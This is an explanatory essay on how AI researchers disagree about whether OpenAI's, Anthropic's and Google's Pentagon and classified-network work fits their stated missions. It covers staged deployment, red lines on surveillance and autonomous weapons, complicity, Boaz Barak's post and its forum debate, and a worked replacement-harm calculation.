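# Staged national security work and the mission of an AI lab: how AI researchers disagree

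## The dispute and the background it needs

An AI lab does national security work when it supplies AI models to military or intelligence bodies, for anything from paperwork to target selection. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, the American companies behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, have all done this work for the US Department of War (the name the Department of Defense, or Pentagon, has used since 2025). All three have also published statements of what they build AI for, and some AI researchers think the work conflicts with those statements. Others think a lab can do the work if it takes a staged approach, starting with less sensitive uses and running a check before each step towards more sensitive ones.

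In March 2026, an unnamed OpenAI researcher told WIRED that the company's staged approach to broad classified deployments had been "measure twice, cut once", and that staff were debating what national security work fits the mission. At the end of February, OpenAI had agreed to run its models on the Pentagon's classified network, a government computer system that holds secret information and is not connected to the public internet, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic’s* (2026). One anonymous employee's account is weak evidence of how OpenAI made that decision, and a colleague said nearly the opposite in March. Daily Sabah's *OpenAI's hardware research leader quits after Pentagon deal* (2026) reports that Caitlin Kalinowski, who oversaw hardware, quit and wrote that the company had not taken enough time.

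In this dispute, "AI researcher" covers people who build, test or study AI systems, inside or outside the labs. It also loosely includes people like Kalinowski, whose field was hardware, and Sarah Shoker, who once led OpenAI's geopolitics team. Chief executives, company lawyers and Pentagon officials, who make the decisions and argue the cases in court, are a separate group. Their claims matter to a disagreement among researchers mainly where researchers respond to them.

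### The published missions

OpenAI states its mission in a short document called the Charter. In it, OpenAI commits to ensuring that artificial general intelligence (AGI) "benefits all of humanity", and defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". OpenAI also promises to "avoid enabling uses of AI or AGI that harm humanity or unduly concentrate power". The Charter doesn't contain the word "military", and its wording is loose enough to support opposing views of defence work. A researcher who thinks such work breaks the mission can point to "all of humanity", since a weapon serves one side of a war, while one who disagrees can point to "unduly", since an elected government's army already holds power that most citizens accept.

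OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, restated the mission in *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), a newer text than the Charter, and promised to resist the technology's potential to "consolidate power in the hands of the few". He also wrote that democratic processes, and not AI labs alone, should settle the key decisions about AI, which one might cite as a reason for deferring to an elected government on defence. He committed the company to caution where it is uncertain, "relaxing constraints with more evidence". This is the staged approach in general form, though Altman was writing about users at large and did not mention the military.

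OpenAI's US tax filings contain another version. Gioino (2026) went through them year by year in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*. In the filings for 2022 and 2023, the mission was to build AI that "safely benefits humanity, unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". The filing for 2024, which came out in November 2025, omits both the safety language and the clause about financial return. Alnoor Ebrahim, a scholar of nonprofit accountability at Tufts University who first noticed the edit, argues that it will be hard to hold OpenAI's boards accountable for safety when neither mission explicitly mentions it.

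The edit changed less than the headline suggests. The new sentence is almost identical to the mission sentence in OpenAI's Charter, which also promises to try to build "safe and beneficial AGI". But Ebrahim is right that a promise in a supporting sentence binds a board less than one in the mission itself. A researcher who accuses OpenAI of breaking a *safety* mission is therefore relying on the Charter's supporting text or on the old filings.

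Anthropic's mission, according to *Claude's Constitution*, which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, is "to ensure that the world safely makes the transition through transformative AI". The company is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit firm with a public purpose written into its founding papers. According to Anthropic's *Making AI systems you can rely on*, that purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly, "for the long-term benefit of humanity". Willison (2026) found that the original 2021 version referred to humanity's "cultural, social and technological improvement".

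Anthropic believes AI may be among the most dangerous technologies in history, but builds it anyway. It calls this a "calculated bet", reasoning that if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have safety-focused labs at the frontier. By the same reasoning, if armies will use AI regardless, it is better for them to get it from a careful lab.

Google's case is different because the company once wrote a ban into its statement of principles. OpenAI also barred military uses until January 2024, but in its usage policies rather than its Charter, as Gizmodo's *Pentagon Reportedly Used Microsoft Workaround to Test OpenAI Models, Despite Ban* recounts. Google's 2018 AI principles listed applications it would not pursue, including weapons and other technology whose main purpose or use is to injure people or to "directly facilitate" injury, and surveillance "violating internationally accepted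 norms". In the same document, Google said it would keep working with governments and the military on cybersecurity, training, recruitment, veterans' healthcare, and search and rescue. So even at its strictest, Google restricted how its technology could be used but did not rule out the military as a customer.

On 4 February 2025 Google dropped the list. Fortune (2025) noted that the company's chief executive had attended President Trump's inauguration weeks earlier, and that a spokesperson, asked about the change, pointed to a blog post that didn't mention the old promises. In that post, titled *Responsible AI*, Google DeepMind head Demis Hassabis and Google senior vice president James Manyika gave their reasons. They wrote that there was a global competition for AI leadership, that democracies should lead it, and that companies and governments with shared values should build AI that, among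 other things, "supports national security".

Under the current text of *Our AI Principles*, Google develops applications where it judges that the likely benefits "substantially outweigh the foreseeable risks", with human oversight and respect for international law and human rights. In 2018 Google already applied this test to technologies with a material risk of harm, but it ruled out weapons and unlawful surveillance without weighing them. The 2025 revision brought weapons and surveillance under the same test. A researcher inside the company who objects to such a project could previously point to a line in the list of exclusions, but now has to win an argument about how much weight the benefits and risks deserve.

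### From paperwork to targets

Much of an army's work resembles that of any large organisation, even though "defence work" suggests weapons. Five kinds of task come up often. Only some of the examples below describe known deployments; the others illustrate the kind of task.

- Office tasks. Staff draft memos and summarise documents. The Pentagon's unclassified platform GenAI.mil, which offers ChatGPT alongside models from Google and xAI, serves more than three million employees, according to The Decoder's *Pentagon pushes AI companies to deploy unrestricted models on classified military networks*.
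- Cyber defence. A model searches the code of a military payroll system for flaws, so that engineers can repair them before an intruder finds them.
- Logistics. A model predicts which spare parts an air base will run short of next month.
- Intelligence analysis. A model translates thousands of intercepted messages and picks out the few that an analyst should read.
- Target selection. A model ranks buildings in drone footage by how likely each is to be a weapons store, and an officer decides which to strike. The Decoder lists weapons targeting among the uses of classified networks.

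The list runs roughly from less to more sensitive, but the categories overlap. A commander can use a forecast of spare parts to work out which aircraft can fly tonight. An address in a summary of intercepted messages may end up on a target list. Finding flaws in one's own software takes the same skill as finding them in someone else's. A single general-purpose model can do all five jobs, so a lab that wants to allow only some of them has to set limits in its contract, in the model's training or in the filters around it.

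The Pentagon has asked AI labs for the full range of national security work at once, so a lab that proceeds in stages is offering less than the Pentagon wants. The Decoder reports that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, told executives in early 2026 that the military wanted their models at every classification level. Semafor's *How OpenAI got comfortable with the Pentagon using ChatGPT* adds that the Pentagon wanted "all lawful uses" even for the chatbot on GenAI.mil, which meant that OpenAI could not set its own limits on acceptable use.

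Outsiders know little about where on this range the labs now work. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) draws on records that the news outlet The Intercept had to sue to obtain. One contract document required OpenAI to test and refine "OpenAI Mission Models" for national security. It defined these as models with "minimal refusal rates", meaning that they seldom decline a request. The Intercept (2026) found no indication in the paperwork of which problems the models were for. A Pentagon spokesperson replied that the phrase appears in no active contract with OpenAI, which leaves open what an expired contract contained.

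### What a supplier can see

Executive Order 13526 sets the American levels of secrecy. Information is secret if its unauthorised disclosure could reasonably be expected to cause "serious damage" to national security, and top secret if the damage would be "exceptionally grave". The Pentagon runs separate networks for data at different levels. Its *DISN Connection Process Guide* lists NIPRNet for sensitive but unclassified data, SIPRNet for secret data, and a further service for top secret data.

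In an ordinary commercial service, the model runs on servers that the lab or a cloud partner controls. Requests pass through the lab's filters, staff can investigate logs that seem suspicious, and the lab can close an account or replace the model with a corrected one overnight. An unclassified government service can keep much of this oversight if the contract allows it.

A secret network physically prevents the arrangement. The Pentagon's rules for cloud services at this level, which Microsoft reproduces in *Department of Defense (DoD) Impact Level 6 (IL6)*, require the hardware to be in a facility approved for classified material. The whole environment must be closed and connect only to SIPRNet, including the "management planes", the controls through which engineers run the service. Employees at the lab's headquarters therefore cannot connect to the system or receive logs from it. A colleague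 with a security clearance may work inside, but cannot take secret prompts back to the people who trained the model. At top secret, even fewer people may look. Microsoft's version of OpenAI's models was not approved for that level until 2025, a company spokesperson told WIRED, according to Gizmodo.

The best evidence on this point comes from a lawsuit. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in *Where things stand with the Department of War* (2026) that the company had received a letter on 4 March confirming its designation as a supply-chain risk, a government finding that a supplier endangers national security. Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. According to Axios' *Anthropic* (2026), the company later stated in a court filing that once the Pentagon has deployed a model, Anthropic cannot monitor it, has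 no technical ability to control it and has no kill switch.

Anthropic had a motive to say so, because the government's theory was that it might sabotage its own product. But at a hearing that S&P Global covered, the government's lawyer did not dispute the claim and conceded that there was no evidence Anthropic could update a model on Pentagon systems without the department's consent, though an audit was still under way. Because the government had every reason to contest the claim and didn't, the claim is probably true, at least for the arrangement that Anthropic had.

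Shoker thinks the opacity created by technical design and policy will severely hinder anyone trying to understand what military AI does in war. "It's black boxes all the way down", she wrote in a post that Mint quotes in *Pentagon quietly began testing OpenAI models in 2023 despite military ban*.

Starting with unclassified work, though, does not necessarily mean starting with safe work, because classification levels reflect how much harm a leak would do rather than how dangerous the work is to automate. A fuel schedule may be secret but fairly harmless to automate, while work with unclassified data can be riskier. TechRadar's *OpenAI is filling the gap left by Anthropic* describes how agencies can buy personal data on US citizens from commercial brokers and use AI models to sort it into detailed profiles.

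### Compatibility and pace

People who argue about the staged approach are often answering different questions. The compatibility question is whether a given kind of national security work fits the lab's mission at all, however well the lab does it. The pace question is whether, if the work can fit, going slowly and checking before each step makes it fit. The carpenter's proverb "measure twice, cut once" is about pace, because it assumes the carpenter has already decided to cut the board.

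AI chatbots still make things up, and The Decoder reports that researchers warn such errors could be deadly in military settings. Starting slowly, with a trial on office work and then on logistics, would show how often a model errs, whether staff catch the mistakes and whether the customer keeps to the agreed terms. For researchers who worry that nobody knows these things yet, a staged approach is a sensible response.

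Being careful does not answer a worry about what the work is for, because care makes a bad use more effective. If a lab spent two years testing a system that builds profiles from purchased data and removed every error, anyone who feared that the system would concentrate power would have more to fear, because it would work. So a researcher can accept that OpenAI was as careful as its anonymous employee said and still object.

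Kalinowski accepted national security work in principle, writing that AI "has an important role in national security", but she objected to how little time OpenAI took. Noam Brown, a researcher who stayed at OpenAI, fits neither position neatly. TechRadar quotes him as saying that the original agreement left legitimate questions open, especially about legal forms of surveillance, and that new wording had addressed them. He added that people's safety should not depend on trusting either the labs or the intelligence agencies. A slower lab would not address that last concern unless somebody outside the lab and the agencies could check its work.

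The questions of pace and mission are not fully separate. Some labs' rules call for a judgement of degree, such as OpenAI's "unduly" or Google's requirement that benefits "substantially outweigh" risks. Under such rules, evidence from early stages helps determine whether later ones fit the mission. Google's 2018 list ruled out weapons in advance. The 2025 text made them a question that more evidence could settle either way, so pace became far more important to the decision. But a trial period would not persuade a researcher who holds that a lab with a safety mission should not help an army at all, and that claim needs an answer before the order of the steps matters.

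## Whether a safety mission permits defence work at all

Some AI researchers think a lab with a safety mission should refuse all military and intelligence work. Others would accept the work if the lab ruled out certain uses, known as red lines, in advance. The most permissive view is that a lab should supply its models for any lawful use and let the government decide how to use them.

The refusal view seldom appears in pure form. Sofia Liguori, a research engineer in London who left Google DeepMind in October 2026, comes close. Mint's *Google DeepMind Pentagon AI contract resignations* reports that she resigned because she thinks the company's technology makes it easier for wars to become more brutal. She also felt ashamed of the company's push for AI in military operations, according to IBTimes UK's *Google DeepMind Staff Break Silence on Military AI Deals*. She might not object to Google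 helping an army with its payroll, but a slower rollout or a tighter contract would not resolve her complaint, which is about what AI does to war.

Anthropic is the clearest case of a lab that accepts defence work within limits. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) listed intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations among Claude's existing uses at national security agencies. He refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or weapons that choose and attack targets with no human involved. Alex Turner, a safety researcher who resigned from Google DeepMind over its Pentagon deal, holds a similar view. In *Why I left Google DeepMind* (Turner, 2026), he reproduces an email telling Google's leaders that he had "no problem with Google working with lawful administrations" of either party. His *A red line and oversight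 Framework for government AI contracts* also suggests that he would accept government work within limits. It pairs a list of red lines with a seven-seat review body. Google's cloud business would hold two of the seats, and the body could delay a deal by ten days at most.

The Pentagon holds the permissive view, and Google comes closest to it of the three labs. IBTimes UK reports that Google's contract allows "any lawful government purpose" but restricts domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. Turner considers those restrictions even weaker than OpenAI's. OpenAI's contract contains the phrase "all lawful purposes", but OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists three red lines: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scoring. OpenAI's stated principles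 therefore align with Anthropic's, though its contract may permit more.

### Defending democracies

OpenAI gave as its main reason for the deal that the American military "absolutely needs strong AI models" while potential adversaries are building AI into their own systems. Amodei wrote of the "existential importance" of using AI to defend democracies. Spelled out, the argument goes roughly like this:

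1. Autocratic states are building AI into their armed forces, and might attack or coerce democracies if they gained a large lead.
2. Democracies can deter them only if their own forces have AI that is at least as good.
3. The best models belong to a handful of private labs, so armed forces can't have them unless a lab supplies them.
4. Humanity would fare badly in a world that AI-equipped autocracies dominated.

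Therefore a lab that works for humanity's benefit may supply democratic armed forces, and perhaps ought to.

Amodei set limits on this argument in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI* reports his central rule that democracies should use AI for defence in all ways "except those which would make us more like our autocratic adversaries". He absolutely rejects a government's use of AI for mass surveillance or mass propaganda against its own people, but considers the same tools legitimate against autocratic adversaries. He finds autonomous weapons and AI strategic advisers harder to judge, because democracies could have good defensive uses for them.

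*The Adolescence of Technology* drew a hostile reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, *AI and Nationalism Are a Deadly Combination*, which accuses Amodei of ignoring the security dilemma. In this dilemma, one country arms in self-defence, its rival mistakes this for preparation for an attack and arms in turn, and both end up less safe. If AI is as dangerous as Amodei thinks, an arms race is about the worst setting in which to develop it. A lab with a safety mission has more reason than most to worry about this, because a race rewards developers who skip safety tests.

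Another point in the same reply is that an autocratic country isn't necessarily aggressive towards other countries. This is logically correct but not very reassuring about Russia, an autocracy that invaded its neighbour. The security dilemma is the better objection, because it can arise even when neither side wants a war.

It doesn't count equally against all defence work, though. A rival has little to fear from an army that fixes flaws in its own payroll software, but a lot to fear from intelligence services that set out to "disrupt and degrade autocracies from the inside", which The Decoder reports Amodei explicitly wants democracies to do. Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist of technology, would go further. In Tech Policy Press' *AI and National Security* she suggests that militarism helps to generate the hostility that justifies it. If she is right, better military AI doesn't deter anyone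 and the argument fails at its second premise. But her claim is about the whole of defence policy, and it would need far more evidence than a dispute about AI contracts can provide.

Even if every premise is true, it follows only that some lab should supply the armed forces. Whether it should be a lab with a safety mission depends partly on whether somebody less careful would otherwise do the work.

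### Who decides how to use force

The Pentagon's case against red lines is about who has the authority to set them. *Pentagon standoff is a decisive moment for how AI will be used*, a New York Times report reprinted in the Indian Express, says that in February 2026 the department had no plans for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons without humans in the loop, according to its own account. But the department maintained that a contractor cannot decide how the government lawfully uses its tools, just as a weapons manufacturer does not decide where its missiles fall.

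1. In a democracy, decisions about force belong to officials whom voters can remove and whom courts and a legislature can check.
2. Nobody elected the executives of AI labs.
3. A lab that writes its own limits into a military contract makes some of those decisions itself.

Therefore a lab should supply the armed forces for any lawful use.

Amodei accepts much of this. He wrote that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions, and that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation. But the conclusion doesn't follow, because a seller can decline a job without taking over the buyer's decisions. Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the standard AI textbook and has campaigned for years against autonomous weapons, made this argument at a Paris conference in February. Turner, who had asked him about it, quotes him defending a company's right to say "we don't want to sell our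 product for that purpose" without facing economic destruction. If a lab refuses, the Pentagon loses a vendor but keeps all its authority over force. The argument is weaker when there are fewer vendors. If only three or four firms can build a frontier model and all of them refuse the same use, their refusal works as a veto, at least until another firm catches up.

The comparison with missiles also has problems. Helen Toner, an AI policy expert at Georgetown University and former OpenAI board member, told the New York Times that officials in Washington see AI as a tool, while its creators see it becoming more like an "entity" that may behave in unexpected ways. And even a missile maker, who doesn't choose targets, tells the air force when the guidance system is likely to fail. Amodei's objection to fully autonomous weapons is mostly a warning of this kind. He thinks today's models are not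 reliable enough, but he allows that such weapons may one day prove critical to national defence and says Anthropic offered to help with the research. His objection is therefore about timing, and better test results could remove it.

He objects to domestic mass surveillance as "incompatible with democratic values", and no test result would change that. So the argument from democratic authority counts mainly against the surveillance red line, where a company does set its own moral judgement against the government's.

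A defender of red lines can reply that the law isn't a good record of what voters decided. Amodei points out that the government needs no warrant to buy the personal data that AI can turn into profiles of citizens. Legislators left that gap before AI surveillance existed, so they weren't choosing to allow it. Turner adds that the Pentagon interprets the law in its own favour. He notes that it insisted strikes on shipwrecked survivors were legal, while independent legal experts had described them as potential war crimes. Platformer doubts the Pentagon's assurances because other parts of the same government were already doing what Amodei had warned about.

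Another question is which elected officials should decide. LawAI's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* starts from the Senate's power to confirm the heads of government departments. If a few AI systems could do nearly all the work of a department, their design would matter at least as much as the choice of its head, so Congress might reasonably have a say in selecting and designing them. This should appeal to anyone who cares about democratic authority, because "any lawful use" leaves the choice to the executive branch alone, which is a rather weak form of democratic control.

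Congress hasn't set up any such procedure, so for now whoever negotiates the contract sets the limits. The Pentagon's argument exposes a weakness in this arrangement, which is that a lab's leaders have no better claim to speak for the public than the officials they negotiate with, even if their judgement is better.

### Complicity

Opponents of defence work often argue that an army will do some seriously wrong things with AI, and that anyone who knowingly builds the means shares responsibility for them. A lab that supplies an army at war knows its model will probably contribute to some such act. Opponents conclude that the lab will share responsibility for that act, and that a mission to benefit humanity can't permit this.

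A lab's responsibility depends on how close it is to the act and how much it knows. The contract records Biddle obtained suggest that labs are fairly close. In July 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI each agreed, for up to $200 million, to build prototypes that would "improve military advantage", among other aims, in areas from "warfighting" to logistics. Sophia Goodfriend, a Cambridge research fellow who studies machine learning and military conflict, told Biddle that engineers were "working in lockstep" with the department on systems for surveillance, targeting and killing. That is one scholar's reading of heavily redacted records, which describe what the companies agreed to build and may differ from what soldiers ended up using. Still, a firm that designs prototypes with its customer is in a different moral position from a shop that sells laptops to anyone.

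OpenAI presents its forward-deployed engineers, employees with security clearances who work alongside the customer, as a safeguard. They probably are one, but they also involve the lab more closely in whatever the customer does. An engineer who works closely enough with a targeting system to catch its errors also shares the blame when the system works as intended, if the strikes are morally wrong. Defenders of the staged approach don't much discuss this problem.

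The argument can also be taken too far. In January 2026 federal officers shot and killed Renée Good and Alex Pretti. Turner learned that Google sold cloud services to agencies in the same department, and he urged the company to stop. The evidence included a government inventory listing Google among the suppliers whose AI improved the department's "operational efficiency". The link between office software and a shooting is thin, and if it were enough to make Google complicit, the department's electricity supplier would be complicit too. Turner may well have been right, though, that Google should have nothing to do with those agencies.

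Refusing to help can also harm people. Amodei calls the partly autonomous weapons in Ukraine vital to the defence of democracy. If he is right, a lab that withheld such help would, by the same reasoning, bear some responsibility for the people the weapons could have protected. So complicity isn't a reason to refuse all defence work unless all use of force is wrong. It can be a reason to refuse work for a particular government in a particular war. That is difficult for a lab to apply, because it signs the contract before it knows what wars its customer will fight or who will be president.

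Liguori's objection avoids that difficulty, since she thinks AI makes war more brutal whoever is fighting. Shoker, formerly of OpenAI, describes one way this could happen. According to IBTimes UK, she told reporters that when AI selects hundreds of targets in a short time, a human operator can hardly review them for errors. This is a good argument against using AI to select targets, but it has little bearing on a model that translates documents or orders spare parts. It therefore supports a red line on target selection better than it supports refusing all defence work.

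### One state or all of humanity

OpenAI and Anthropic both promise to benefit humanity. Supplying military AI to one state seems to break that promise, because the AI helps that state against others and sometimes helps it kill their citizens.

The limits labs have negotiated illustrate the conflict. The wording OpenAI added to its agreement on 2 March 2026 rules out surveillance of "U.S. persons and nationals". Amodei objects to domestic mass surveillance but supports lawful foreign intelligence work. Well over 90% of the people the missions cover are not American, and the surveillance red lines do not protect most of them.

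A lab can answer that taking one side sometimes serves everyone. A defence lawyer works for one client, and the whole court system is fairer because she does. In the same way, well-armed democracies might keep a peace that benefits everyone, including people living under the autocracies they deter. Whether this argument works depends on what "benefits all of humanity" means. If it refers to the overall result, a lab can harm some people and still keep its promise. If it means that each person should gain, or at least that the lab shouldn't knowingly help to harm anyone, the lab breaks its promise by working on a targeting system, however the war turns out.

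Even on the looser reading, the lab has to trust the state it arms. *On The Adolescence of Technology*, a long review, agrees with Amodei about export controls and much else but is sceptical on this point. The reviewer argues that it isn't obviously good or bad for one nation to gain power over another, and that the country most likely to use AI to impose its will on others is presumably the United States. Whether or not the reviewer is right, OpenAI and Anthropic take the opposite for granted. Neither company's statement about its Pentagon work argues that American military strength benefits the rest of the world.

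### Boaz Barak's reluctant acceptance

Boaz Barak works at OpenAI on alignment, the problem of making AI systems behave as people intend. On 3 March 2026, days after OpenAI announced its deal, he published *Mass surveillance, red lines, and a crazy weekend* (Barak, 2026) in a personal capacity. His first argument is about opportunity cost. Because AI companies have limited resources and attention, he argues, they should work on AI's many purely beneficial applications, such as science, healthcare and education, or even on ordinary commercial products, before anything to do with weapons or spying. If someone has to do the military work, he would prefer it not to be OpenAI.

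Defence work competes with a large lab's other work more for people than for money. The Pentagon contracts of 2025 were worth at most $200 million each, and The Indian Express put Anthropic's value in February at about $380 billion, so a large lab could reply that it can afford to do both. But OpenAI has promised to involve safety and alignment researchers with security clearances, and there are not many of them. Barak himself expects safeguards for unfamiliar uses to be hard to build, with clearance adding complications. Going slowly takes more of the same people's time, because they are needed for each check before a further step. Still, the objection that defence work displaces other work can only show that the other work should come first. It doesn't show that defence work is wrong, and it no longer holds if the military need is urgent enough.

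Barak never argues that the need is urgent. He writes "Alas, we can't always get what we want" and turns to how OpenAI should handle a deal it has already made. He argues that Americans needn't give up their freedoms for protection, because two oceans, thousands of nuclear weapons and a military budget larger than China's and Russia's combined already make the country fairly safe. Those reasons also count against his employer's claim that the military "absolutely needs" its models.

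He accepts the work within limits. He is glad that the agreement excludes domestic mass surveillance and, for now, the Pentagon's intelligence agencies, whose workloads are the most sensitive. He thinks OpenAI should start with the easier cases. He hopes the publicity will lead the industry to track mass analysis of personal data as a serious risk, as it already tracks help with bioweapons and cyberattacks. He says it is too soon to "declare victory" because the real test will be the safeguards that OpenAI has yet to build.

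Barak worries most that AI will concentrate power. Authoritarian rulers have always needed a large, obedient bureaucracy. In East Germany, he notes, one per cent of the population served as informants, on top of the full-time secret police. Any of those people might leak secrets or refuse an order. AI agents that obey whoever controls their training or their prompts would do neither. A lab that supplies a government with such agents to replace its officials therefore helps remove a check on that government's power.

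Barak imagines AI agents replacing the staff of the Internal Revenue Service, the American tax agency, a job he thinks current models could already largely do. The agency's leaders then order investigations of their political enemies. Each agent receives a name and a file and carries out a competent audit. Even a well-aligned agent may have no way of knowing that somebody chose the name for political reasons, because a language model, Barak writes, "is born at the beginning of a task and dies at its end". A human auditor reads the news and may notice that everyone she is auditing this month belongs to the opposition.

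The wrong in this story is the choice of whom to audit, and it can happen without any model misbehaving. Training each agent to refuse improper requests would not help much, because no single agent sees that choice and each request looks proper. The example also challenges the assumption that paperwork is the safe part of government work, since a tax audit is paperwork.

The contrast with human officials makes humans look a little better than they are, since East Germans did serve as informants. A separate AI system could also check the full list of audits for political bias. Barak agrees that AI can scale up oversight as well as surveillance, but somebody has to insist on the oversight, and the leaders in his story would not. A proposal like LawAI's would help here, since Congress could examine the system before the agency relied on it. The tax agency is also not part of the Pentagon, and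 Barak stresses that OpenAI's contract does not involve domestic agencies. But he thinks the lesson still applies, because secrecy makes abuse harder to detect. He suggests that without Edward Snowden's leaks, the public might never have heard of the National Security Agency's overreach.

Someone who favours defence work can accept all of this and still do most of it. Concentration of power is a reason to refuse the jobs in which a person's refusal used to matter. Amodei applies the same reasoning to weapons. According to The Decoder, his main fear about autonomous drones is that too few "fingers on the button" would let a handful of people run a drone army without anyone else's cooperation. Neither he nor Barak concludes that labs should stay out of defence. One counter-argument is that a lab which refuses the government keeps the power for itself, and its executives are harder to vote out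 than a government.

Barak ranks domestic surveillance above war as a danger, partly because a government has unique power over its own residents. It can tax, prosecute and imprison them, which foreign governments and companies mostly cannot. In comments on the post, he added that any government has an incentive to spy on people to stay in power, but he sees no such built-in incentive to deploy an unreliable weapon. This seems too optimistic about weapons. An army afraid of falling behind may well field something before it is ready, and IBTimes UK quotes the Pentagon's Emil Michael as saying that "speed defines victory in the AI era".

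Barak calls the prospect of OpenAI's models helping humans to select targets "a very heavy burden", and wants very extensive testing of safety and reliability before it happens. This makes targeting a question about how fast to proceed, whereas he treats surveillance as a question about the mission. Even if testing shows that a model rarely mistakes a school for an arms depot, it can't show that OpenAI ought to be helping with the war.

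### The quarrel in the comments

Barak also posted the piece on LessWrong, a forum where many people who work on AI safety write. A non-American reader there was appalled that an alignment researcher still worked at a lab that, the reader wrote, was helping the government wage an aggressive war. In this critic's view, alignment researchers had set out to secure a good future for all humanity but were instead aligning AI with its powerful owners and leaving everyone else exposed.

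Another reader answered that one should separate the technical problem of alignment from the question of whom the AI is aligned to, and that technical work is valuable even if the second question is being handled badly. The distinction is a good one, since a method for making models reliable doesn't by itself determine whom they serve. But it doesn't settle whether a researcher should give the method to an employer who has already decided whom the models will serve.

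The critic illustrated this point with reinforcement learning from human feedback, a way of training models on people's ratings of their answers. It worked very well as an alignment technique, but the critic argued that labs then used the extra control to move faster and left outsiders with more risk than before. The critic also compared alignment researchers with the scientists who invented nuclear weapons and gave them to politicians, and thought that people who align AI to its owners should quit. The reader who had drawn the distinction agreed that labs tend to use safety gains to move faster, but would not go as far as the critic. The critic wanted power to be spread widely enough for ordinary people to keep correcting it, but admitted having no idea how to bring that about.

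Barak replied that OpenAI was not helping with the war in Iran at that point, since its deployment lay in the future, and that he would not say he was "OK" with the war. But he said that an elected government may take an action he disagrees with, including going to war. He called it a "whole different matter" if the government tries to use his system to undermine the democratic process and stay in power indefinitely.

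There is a serious argument for this. Voters can punish a government for a bad war only if they can still vote it out, so protecting elections protects the means of correcting everything else. But the people being bombed can't vote in those elections. The critic replied that Barak was working towards giving the American government the power to do anything it wanted to a foreigner, and calling it alignment. Barak's distinction doesn't meet this objection, because it relies on the consent of an electorate that excludes foreigners. He says in the post that keeping the intelligence agencies out somewhat eases his worry about surveillance of people abroad, though he knows they are excluded only for the time being.

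The critic overstated one point, because a ban on autonomous weapons protects foreigners more than anyone, since armies mostly point their weapons abroad. Anthropic and OpenAI both include such a ban among their red lines. The protection is limited, because the ban requires a human to be involved in a strike but does not restrict whom that person may target.

Another commenter raised a practical objection to taking sides, suggesting that a Chinese military strategist would be much less alarmed by an American firm building world-changing AI if the firm had not enthusiastically offered to use it against China. This worry is more pressing than the philosophical one for a lab whose mission may one day need Chinese cooperation on safety, and nobody in the exchange answered it properly.

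Another reader asked Barak what would stop the Pentagon from switching to another vendor or a free downloadable model and carrying out mass surveillance within a year or so, even if OpenAI's safeguards worked. The reader thought the principled course was to campaign for a change in the law. Barak agreed that the law should catch up, and hoped that labs could first establish good practices that would later be written into regulation. His case for accepting work he would rather not do therefore relies heavily on the idea that a lab working with the Pentagon can change the rules for everyone.

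## Whether taking part gives a lab influence

People who have doubts about military AI but defend supplying it usually make two claims. One is that if a careful lab refuses, a less careful one will supply the model, so refusing makes things worse. The other is that a supplier gains influence, because the Pentagon will accept safer terms to get a model it needs, and officials will listen to the lab when they decide how to use AI.

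The claim that a careful lab does less harm than its replacement depends on the claim that taking part gives a lab influence, because a lab needs some influence over the customer to stay careful under contract. If the Pentagon can make every supplier accept the same terms, it matters much less which lab signs.

### The replacement argument in numbers

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a military model causes 6 units of harm if a careful lab supplies it, 10 if a less careful replacement does, and none if nobody does. Let *p* be the chance that a replacement steps in when the careful lab refuses. The expected harm from refusing is then 10*p*, which is less than the 6 units from supplying only if *p* is below 60%.

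The threshold is the careful lab's harm divided by the replacement's. If its safeguards work very well and it does only 2 units of harm, the threshold falls to 20%, and the lab should supply unless it is fairly confident that nobody would replace it. If the safeguards hardly work and it does 9 units, the threshold is 90%. So anyone who doubts that safeguards work on a classified network should also doubt the replacement argument.

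Someone who thinks democracies need military AI to deter attacks will object to counting zero harm when the army goes without a good model. If going without one does 4 units of harm, because weakness invites aggression, then refusing does 10*p* + 4(1 − *p*), or 4 + 6*p*, which is less than 6 only if *p* is below a third. If going without one does more than 6 units of harm, refusing is worse whatever the chance of replacement. Two researchers can therefore agree on every fact about the AI market and still disagree about whether to refuse, because they disagree about deterrence.

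Replacing the lab also takes time. If the contract would run for five years and a rival needs a year to get its model working on the same systems, the rival does only four fifths of the harm, or 8 units, and the threshold rises from 60% to 75%.

All of this assumes that only the total harm counts. A researcher who thinks people are specially responsible for what they do themselves will reject the calculation. A hired killer can't excuse himself by pointing out that someone else would have taken the job, even if that person would have been crueller. This objection is convincing for murder, but less so for work that might be permissible.

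### Other effects of signing or refusing

Even someone who counts only harm should consider how a lab's decision affects the terms its rivals get. If the lab signs a weak contract, the Pentagon can show the next lab that a safety-focused competitor accepted those terms. If it refuses in public, rivals may insist on the same limits. If a refusal makes the replacement more careful and cuts its harm from 10 to 7, the threshold rises to about 86%. But a rival that has watched the government punish the first lab may ask for less than it otherwise would. If that raises the rival's harm to 12, the threshold falls to 50%.

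The labs' decisions affect the chance of replacement too. Three labs might each prefer that nobody do a particular job. But if each expects the others to accept, each may conclude that its own refusal would achieve nothing, and accept. Their expectations would be right only because they all reason this way. If they could trust one another to refuse, the chance of replacement would drop sharply.

Something like this looked possible for about a day in February 2026. Altman told OpenAI's staff in a memo that he would draw the same red lines as Anthropic on mass surveillance and autonomous lethal weapons. Axios' *Sam Altman says OpenAI shares Anthropic's red lines in Pentagon fight* noted that if firms like Google followed, the Pentagon would find it much harder to replace Claude. But Altman also said in the memo that he wanted a classified deal for OpenAI.

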